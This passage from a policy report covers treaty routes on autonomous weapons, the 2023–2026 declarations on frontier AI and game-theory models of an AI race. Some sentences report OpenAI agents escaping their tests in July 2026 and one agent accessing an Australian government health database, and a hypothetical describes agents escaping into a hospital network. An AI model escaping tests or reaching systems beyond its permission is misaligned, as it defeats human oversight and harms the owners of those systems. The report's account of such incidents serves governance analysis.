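Campaigners have twice faced much the same situation in the CCW and left it. In May 1996, after a long review conference, the CCW's parties adopted stricter rules on anti-personnel mines but no ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa to sign a ban treaty by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first draft. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition that six organisations founded in 1992, worked closely with the sympathetic governments and sat in on the negotiations.

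The negotiators of the Mine Ban Treaty met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, so no state had a veto. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when the other states refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, which forbids using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines.

States also went outside the CCW to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded. In November 2006, states at the CCW's review conference did not agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway announced that it would organise talks itself. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin.

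The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel joined neither the Mine Ban Treaty nor the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Even so, parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and parties to the cluster convention had destroyed all their declared stocks by the end of 2023. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to roughly 3,500 in 2013, partly because wars ended and because of clearance that would have happened anyway. By 2024 the number had risen back above 6,000, with many of the casualties in Myanmar, Syria and Ukraine.

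The treaties also had some effect on countries that had not joined them. The United States stopped making anti-personnel mines in 1997, and its last manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016, citing the political climate among its reasons. But the United States had no legal duty to maintain this restraint, and after Russia invaded Ukraine, it sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024.

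Legally binding bans have limits too. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which never joined. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions convention. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty, although the treaty doesn't provide for suspension and doesn't let a state at war complete a withdrawal. More than 150 countries remain in the treaty, but the withdrawals suggest that a ban the major military powers haven't joined lasts best among states that don't expect to fight one of those powers.

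### A treaty without the military powers, or a weaker one with them

Several supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons now want to negotiate it outside the CCW. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway to prepare a "parallel process" like those that led to the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly is another possible route. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by majority vote in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. In 2017, a conference it had set up produced a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

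Landmines were easier to ban. Rich armies could manage without them, and mines had been maiming farmers and children for decades, so campaigners could show exactly whom a ban would protect. Autonomous weapons may decide future battles, especially where jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. They can also be harder to identify than mines, because software might let the same drone operate with a human operator one day and without one the next. States that gave up mines when they faced little threat may be slower to give up autonomous weapons.

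A treaty joined only by the states that want one would still bind its members' armies and arms makers, and it would settle definitions that CCW states have argued over since 2014. It couldn't protect people from the states that stayed out. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can also buy or build autonomous weapons. Treaty members could at least stop supplying these people and groups, although many of the parts are ordinary commercial electronics.

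The opposite choice is to accept whatever the major powers will sign. States faced that choice in 2011, when the United States, Russia and China supported a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. About 50 states, most of them supporters of the 2008 convention, rejected it because they feared it would legitimise the weapons it still allowed. This time the consensus rule helped the campaigners, because it let these states block the protocol. The campaigners kept their strict standard, but the protocol would have required the United States to give up a good part of its stockpile, and no treaty yet specifically limits the cluster munitions of any of the three powers.

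States don't always have to choose between a weak treaty that includes the great powers and a strong one that doesn't, as the rules on landmines show. The CCW's weaker rules of 1996 bind the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel, all of which stayed out of the ban on anti-personnel mines. They must, for instance, make their anti-personnel mines detectable and fence or monitor many minefields. Russia has broken some of these rules in Ukraine, so joining a treaty doesn't guarantee that a great power will comply with it. But the two treaties have coexisted for more than 25 years without obvious harm to the stronger one.

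Governments that want a ban could do the same now by staying in the CCW talks while they negotiate a stricter treaty elsewhere. The main risk is that hesitant governments will use the CCW talks as a reason to wait until 2028. An outside process needn't take that long. States signed the Mine Ban Treaty 14 months after Axworthy's invitation, and the cluster munitions treaty 22 months after the first conference in Oslo.

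## What have governments agreed on frontier AI, and where do they divide?

Governments have made less progress on frontier AI than on autonomous weapons, where they have a mandate to write a text. By early December 2026 they had issued a series of non-binding declarations and signed one new treaty, which sets up an organisation. The United States and China had also promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Formal negotiations on a treaty to limit the most capable models had not begun.

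The table shows which of these steps the two countries with nearly all the frontier developers have joined.

| Date | Text or step | Participants | Legal status | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Non-binding | Yes | Yes |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | 27 countries and the EU | Non-binding | Yes | No |
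| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 countries | Non-binding | No | Yes |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 86 countries and two organisations | Non-binding | Yes | Yes |
| July 2026 | Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries | Treaty | No | Yes |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Non-binding | No | No |
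| 25–26 September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two countries | Political promise | Yes | Yes |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Nine countries and nine companies | Non-binding | No | No |
| 30 November 2026 | Manchester Compact | None yet | Proposal | – | – |

### The summits and the UN bodies

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries that signed its declaration agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but took on no duties. The summit's practical result was a group of government institutes that test models, beginning with Britain's.

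At the Seoul summit six months later, companies made their safety commitments, and 27 countries and the EU promised to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, hoping to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. But France broadened that meeting to include more about investment and jobs, and the thresholds didn't appear. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation, while the British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and national security. The United States and China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later.

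The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and writes reports that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular meeting of governments and others, and it cannot make rules. In February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour of the panel's membership and two voted against, one of which was the United States.

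*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Dialogue, which took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel released a preliminary report there on AI's risks and opportunities, with evidence of human rights violations and harm to children. Secretary-General Guterres announced several initiatives, including a Global Fund for AI and a network to help countries build their AI skills. In September the panel published an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their tests that summer. Such reports help governments that have no testing institute of their own and would otherwise have to rely on what the company says.

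### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the year before. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists founders including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. Guterres attended the ceremony.

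The agreement is a treaty, so it can create legal duties for the states that complete the process of joining, but it doesn't seem to create many. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) lists the organisation's principles, such as respect for the UN Charter and "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". The organisation is meant to promote cooperation and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". The article mentions no duties for members to test models, report incidents or restrain their companies. A founding treaty usually obliges members mainly to pay for the organisation and take part in running it.

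Many of the members probably joined to get help with using AI. China's foreign ministry said the proposal reflected the aspirations of the Global South and would help bridge the "AI divide", the gap between countries that can build and use advanced AI and those that can't. The organisation could later write safety standards or host talks on a stricter treaty. But a limit agreed there would bind Chinese developers and not American ones, so China has little reason to accept one.

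### What the Call for Control asks

Finland and Norway took a different approach that September, publishing a one-page appeal when leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed it, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The United States and China did not sign, and France, Britain, Japan and India were not on the first list of signatories.

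The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by outsiders with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

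Some press reports made the Call sound stronger than it is. Garekar (2026) wrote in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that the Call demands binding government oversight in place of corporate self-regulation, but the word "binding" doesn't appear in the Call. The signatories ask companies for "mandatory" testing but don't say who would compel them. A government could satisfy the request about an institution by studying the idea and rejecting it. Even if the institution existed and a developer crossed one of its thresholds, the only response the Call describes is a meeting of states.

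The Call still goes further than the summit declarations in one respect. Leaders from 20 countries named verification as a job for an international body. Without verification, a limit on frontier AI would be hard to trust.

### The Security Council and Singapore's suggestion

On 23 September France, as president of the UN Security Council, held a ministerial briefing on the risks of frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an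 OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had said much the same there a year earlier, more bluntly.

The choice of forum matters because the Security Council can impose binding decisions on every UN member without a ratified treaty. A briefing produces no such decision, though, and the United States and China can each veto a proposed decision. The General Assembly can start treaty negotiations by majority vote, so the United States couldn't stop them there, but the Assembly can't make any country join the resulting treaty.

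Three days later, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, urged the Assembly to keep every possibility open, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", Garekar reports. He was inviting governments to consider such a treaty, which is well short of the formal proposal that the headlines suggested. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, also called for a common legal framework in his speech.

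Balakrishnan was clearer about what the rules should do. He thought it was too late for a halt, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake, so he asked for testing before deployment and "clear limits on what autonomous systems can do". He also suggested an institution to set technical standards, citing the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency as examples. These are very different models, since the first mostly coordinates standards and radio frequencies, while the second sends inspectors into nuclear plants.

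### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, and published no agreement. That November, Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks. Four days later, shortly before meeting Xi, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)).

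At the end of Xi's visit, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed on the American name. Neither government described the arrangement as a treaty.

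Berkowitz also notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. That was still true in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Suppose a Chinese company's agents escape from a test and enter an American hospital's network. Nothing published specifies whether the Chinese government would have to report this, or how soon. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was much more exact, requiring each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war.

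Even a vague channel could help, because an official who sees foreign software breaking into a power company needs to know quickly whether it is an attack or a failed experiment. Bessent was thinking of this kind of problem when he said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command" (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump, however, had said in late September that he didn't want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

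The dialogue was due to meet in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on the 19th, during a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had agreed there should be at least minimum guardrails but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi asked for more coordination on AI's safety risks, but mentions neither guardrails nor a separate session of the dialogue. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the dialogue had met or produced anything.

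Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The summit had not yet taken place.

### The duties in the Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. The resulting declaration is the year's most detailed, and both governments and companies signed it. The table lists its main promises, taken from the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

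| Who promises | What they promise | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Disclose models' capabilities, limits and known risks | A plain commitment, with no deadline or format |
| Developers | Support evaluation by independent experts | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Developers | Have ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use | A plain commitment, for operations "within their control" |
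| All signatories | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Depends on each country having such standards |
| All signatories | Publish evaluation findings in a common format | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| All signatories | Share warnings of serious incidents | They "recognize the value" of this and will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Governments | Give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | A plain commitment |

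The shutdown promise is the most valuable. It covers training and internal use, where OpenAI's agents escaped in July and where most AI laws are weakest. But the signatories don't say what should trigger a shutdown. The promise to follow national standards requires nothing of developers in countries that have none. Governments also recognised a need for clear rules on who pays when AI causes large-scale damage across borders, but didn't propose any.

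The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Its main gap is the lack of shared risk limits, meaning levels of danger at which all the signatories agree that a developer must stop. The criticism is fair, and it applies to governments as much as companies. Many governments promised at Seoul in 2024 to work out thresholds for severe risk, and two and a half years later they still had none in common. The declaration's supporters could reasonably reply that common evaluation methods have to come first, since a limit means little if every laboratory measures danger differently. But nothing in the text commits anyone to move on to limits once those methods exist.

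According to the Dutch government, the signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc's list leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adds the company Sakana AI.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion. The European Commission, which had signed the Finnish and Norwegian Call, also did not sign, nor did Germany or Singapore. Neither list of signatories includes xAI or any Chinese developer. Twenty-four countries had signed at least one of the two texts, and only five had signed both.

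### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which the Prime Minister's Office published that day, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

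The G20 is an attractive place to try this because it includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa and the EU, and so brings together governments that have signed rival texts. It works by consensus and issues political declarations, so the compact is likely to be soft law unless the governments take it to another forum. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But Britain could already legislate for London-based Google DeepMind, and it would have a stronger case abroad if it had first adopted the rules it wants from others.

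### Where the positions differ

Nearly every government says that people should stay in control of AI. Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and the Finnish and Norwegian Call, Bessent and Burnham used similar words. None of them has defined control in a way that would rule out a particular model or experiment, which is partly why the phrase is so easy to accept. Incident reporting is a more concrete area of overlap, appearing in the Call, the Paris Call, the US–China channel and the plan for the Manchester Compact. It may therefore be the easiest subject for a first precise duty.

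The United States accepts talks about risk but opposes international bodies with authority over AI. Its main worry is losing its lead. Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation meant to hold the technology back and would not allow such regulation. His administration is willing to deal directly with China when it sees an American interest, as it did over the incident channel, but it also uses pressure, announcing tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

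China expresses more support for global governance and wants the UN, or the new organisation in Shanghai, to lead it. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it also objected to exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold other countries back, which amounts to an objection to American chip controls. China joined the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and Delhi, but not the Call or the Paris Call, the two texts that cover testing and verifying frontier models in the most detail. Both came from groups of mostly American allies, so China may have stayed out as much because of who proposed them as because of their content.

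The EU has less difficulty with binding rules, since it already has the AI Act and has ratified the Council of Europe's convention. Von der Leyen signed a statement that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control" and that the UN should consider a new institution. European governments have still backed different efforts. Germany, Spain, Denmark and Ireland signed the Call but are not on the Paris list, while France is on the list but did not sign the Call. The two texts hardly conflict, so the split may be an accident of diplomacy and timing.

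Middle powers such as Singapore, Canada and Norway have few or no frontier developers but are exposed to what American and Chinese developers do. They want shared rules because they can't set rules alone. "Rules do not stop us or slow us down," Balakrishnan said, comparing them to the brakes on a fast car. He also wanted every state to have a real say, not only those with the "most advanced models, the deepest pockets" or the most weapons.

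Developing countries put more weight on access. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September, up from five speeches four years earlier, and the UN reported that the main themes were control, accountability and "equitable access". A country with no frontier developers gives up little if others accept limits on training, but it could lose a good deal if those limits also made models, chips or expertise more expensive or kept them in a few rich countries. The Finnish and Norwegian Call promises to avoid "widening the gap between countries" and asks that every region have access to trusted evaluation. Kenya and South Africa signed it, but it includes no money, and Guterres's Global Fund for AI is only a few months old. China is offering cooperation through an organisation that already has ten African founding members, so Western governments that want wide support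 for safety rules will probably have to offer developing countries more than a part in the discussions.

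## Why is it hard for states to accept common limits?

Some governments that want AI kept under human control may not want binding limits on it. Even those that do can fail to agree on limits, because no higher authority can make states keep their promises. Each government has to guess what its rivals will do, and simple game theory models help show when those guesses lead to restraint.

### Two games between two AI powers

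Suppose two AI powers can each either race to build the strongest possible systems or hold back until developers can show that such systems are safe. The table gives invented payoffs for one state, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

| Outcome for the state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 5 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | −0.8 |
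| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | −1.5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, two states are in the same position as the two firms in the earlier example that both break a safety rule. Each state does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (5 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. Here a state prefers to hold back if its rival does (a payoff of 3 against 2), but prefers to race if its rival races (−0.8 against −1.5). Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* − 1.5(1 − *q*) from restraint and 2*q* − 0.8(1 − *q*) from racing. Restraint has the higher expected payoff when *q* is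 at least about 0.41. A treaty in a stag hunt mainly has to reassure each side that the other will hold back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it also has to deter cheating.

Scholars disagree about which game in game theory describes competition over AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. Writing in *Fortune*, Babic and Wong (2026) take a similar view of competition between the United States and China. *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* (Capri, 2026) sees a prisoner's dilemma in military AI, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does too. In Root's one-round model, the two countries end up sabotaging each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth.

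The disagreement is mostly about payoffs, which nobody can measure. Long before the AI debate, the political scientist James Fearon complained in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that the theory gives no guidance on what states want, so the analysis depends mostly on the argument over their preferences.

### Beliefs about the risk and the prize

The two columns in the table describe the same race under different beliefs about its danger. In the prisoner's dilemma column, states believe there is no danger of disaster. In the stag hunt column, they believe that any race, by one state or both, has a 30% chance of ending in a loss of control that each state values at −5. Racing alone is then worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × (−5) = 2, while joint restraint avoids the danger and is still worth 3.

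The game changes when the risk passes 20%, because racing alone is then worth less than 3. If leaders think the prize for racing alone is worth 10, the threshold rises to about 47%. If they keep the original prize but value the disaster at −95 instead of −5, a risk of just over 2% is enough. Two governments that agree on the risk of catastrophe can therefore still face different games if they value the prize or the disaster differently.

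*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the American research organisation RAND, models two countries competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks. The first country to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Two equally cautious countries each have a 50% chance of being first, but a cautious country whose rival races has a smaller chance, *x*. Racing against a cautious rival therefore has an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If either country races, both lose *c* because of the danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is greater than *c*, and otherwise a coordination game like the stag hunt. With *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so both countries must expect to lose more than 12 from the danger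 before joint restraint becomes stable.

Joint racing is always stable in this model, because a country that faces a racer bears the full danger whether it races or not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that the danger depends on how careful the winner is, so a careful state can prevent disaster by winning. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if a racer wins. If the rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas make joint restraint stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state would stop even if the other raced. A state that is clearly behind needs more persuading than the leader, since racing may be its only chance of catching up.

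Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing polls, expert statements, the AI summits and the new testing institutes. (Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.) The trend in opinion is real, but founding a testing institute takes little commitment and doesn't show that a government would give up the chance to win the AI race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American beliefs about the rewards of winning are the bigger obstacle for now.

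### Restraint when the game repeats

States can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma if they play it repeatedly, because each can punish the other later. Suppose both promise to hold back until one of them races, and then to race forever. Let δ be the weight a state puts on next year relative to this year, so that δ = 0.5 means next year counts half as much.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A state that breaks the promise gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint holds if

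3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

Now suppose the rival doesn't notice a breach for three periods. The cheating state collects 5 in each of those periods before the punishment starts, so cheating is worth 5(1 + δ + δ²) + δ³/(1 − δ). The same multiplication gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ³, so δ³ must be at least 0.5. The cube root of 0.5 is about 0.79, so each state must now value the next period at 79% or more of the present one. States need less patience to keep to the limits when breaches are detected sooner.

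The weight δ also reflects how likely the game is to continue. If a government sees a 30% chance each year that someone will build a system that settles the contest for good, its δ can be at most about 0.7. At that value, restraint would survive if each side noticed breaches at once, but not if they took three years to discover. Abraham and colleagues similarly argue that AGI can arrive only once and leaves no later rounds for punishing anyone. In their repeated game, cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and when careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. Campaigners who warn that superintelligence is close may therefore be making restraint harder, unless they also convince governments that it is very dangerous.

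Punishing a breach forever is also risky, because one false alarm would end restraint permanently. Milder punishments let restraint resume after a mistake, but they deter less.

### Relative gains and military use

A state may reject a deal that would benefit both sides because its rival would gain more and could use the advantage against it. Political scientists call this the relative-gains problem. In AI, the main concern is military power, because a model that finds security flaws for a software company can also find them for an army. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate, either by locating its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by giving its enemy an impenetrable missile defence. A government with that fear won't accept a limit that keeps it behind, nor will the leading state accept one that lets its rival catch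 up.

Governments may be able to overcome their concerns about relative gains. Fearon found little evidence in trade disputes that governments turned down deals because they feared the other side would use its gains to make threats. They were mostly bargaining hard. This is only mildly reassuring, since few trade deals affect a country's nuclear deterrent. But according to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon also doubts that even superintelligence could easily defeat the countermeasures protecting nuclear forces. Relative gains also matter less when both sides face the same danger, because neither benefits from a system that nobody controls. States should therefore find it easier to ban a particularly dangerous experiment than to cap overall capability.

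### Promises that a stronger state could break

Two states can both prefer a bargain to conflict and still reject it because one of them can't be trusted to keep it later. Fearon (1995) identified this commitment problem as one of the reasons rational states go to war. Suppose the United States and China agree to share the benefits of advanced AI, and one of them then gains a decisive lead. The leader no longer needs the agreement, and the other state is too weak to punish a violation. A state that expects to fall behind can foresee this, so it has reason to race, or even to attack, while it still can.

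The threat of retaliation supports restraint in the repeated game but fails here. Fearon noted the same difficulty in civil wars, where a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal may weaken its opponents so badly that they can't strike back. Patience doesn't help much either, because a state that cares about the future has more reason to prevent a permanent loss of power.

The problem is only this severe if AI can shift power quickly, and experts disagree about that. New abilities require procurement, manufacturing and training before they change an army, and spies may erode a lead before it becomes decisive. Rendall and colleagues also mention that advanced AI might help states monitor agreements or make binding commitments, but this offers little help to governments that want an agreement before such AI exists. Even an exaggerated fear of a sudden power shift can do harm if it makes leaders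 quicker to act in a crisis.

### Holding out for better terms

States that want a deal and could enforce it still have to choose among many possible deals. For instance, a cap on training compute at today's highest level would suit the leader, while a cap that left room to catch up would suit its rival. In Fearon's model, states first bargain over terms, each waiting for the other to give way, and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce what they agreed.

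When states expect to deal with each other for many years, an agreement is easier to enforce but harder to reach. Each side has reason to hold out for better terms, because it would benefit from them for a long time and a patient state loses relatively little by waiting. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. If neither side gives way immediately, the average wait is a year, with a 63% chance of agreement by then. With a discount rate of 2%, his formula gives an average wait of five years and only an 18% chance of agreement in the first year.

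Fearon thinks this helps explain the early Cold War. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, argued that the Soviet economy couldn't match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States shouldn't give up this bargaining power without getting enough in return. American officials who expect chip export controls to widen their lead have a similar reason to wait, as do Chinese officials who expect to catch up.

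The model's main weakness is that it allows only two deals. When the parties can agree on something in between, bargaining theory makes no firm prediction, and in some models they agree at once. A compute cap is a number, so it should be easier to compromise on than ownership of an island. States also hold out less when delay harms them more or the agreement covers a shorter period. A two-year limit would put less at stake than a permanent one, but it would also leave less time to punish a breach.

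Fearon also predicts that governments will sign vague texts, or not bargain seriously, if they expect that no deal can be enforced. The AI summit declarations fit that prediction, but they would look much the same if the governments didn't want limits.

### Disagreement about the danger

Abraham and colleagues assume in their model that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If instead one government believes it is in a stag hunt and the other, which doubts that AI could escape control, believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, the sceptical government races whatever its rival does. The worried one would rather hold back, but it races too once it realises this, so one sceptical government is enough to prevent restraint.

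Evidence doesn't easily settle such differences, because governments can't count an AI system's abilities the way they count missiles. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London institute Chatham House, points out that private companies carry out most technical evaluations and have commercial reasons to withhold what they find.

There is some common ground. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries contributed to the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026. Its chairman, Yoshua Bengio, said international agreement is now in every country's rational interest, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026). Joint restraint is in every country's interest in both games, but in a prisoner's dilemma each country still wants to cheat.

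Governments can also accept the same rule for different reasons. One might support tight security around model weights to keep them from terrorists, and another to keep them from a foreign rival. Uncertainty can even help. Roussel and colleagues find that rivals have more reason to pause when they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence, because racing is then less certain to benefit them.

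### States without frontier models

Most states have no frontier developer to restrain, and many care more about access to AI than about limits on it. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that even middle powers worry about being cut off from the best models, which makes them reluctant to press for strict rules. Support from these states would also do little to solve the problem between the United States and China, because fifty other signatures would not make China less likely to race ahead if the United States held back.

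Middle powers still have some influence. Wilkinson and colleagues note that they can offer neutral places to negotiate, cast deciding votes in international bodies and control important points in the supply chain. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that more of them now see a need to cooperate. If they bought only from developers that met a common standard, they could make racing somewhat less profitable. But Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, accepts that Britain's effort to secure global guardrails needs the United States and China to take part.

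### Winning approval at home

A government can agree to a treaty that its legislature then rejects. The US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against. Democrats will control the next Senate, but an AI treaty would still need many Republican votes.

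Opponents can shape a treaty without winning a vote. In the early 1960s, senators insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union as a condition for banning all nuclear tests, and the Soviets refused. In 1963, President Kennedy settled for a ban that left out underground tests and required no inspections. Roussel and colleagues point out that elections matter too, because a party trying to keep power may favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest.

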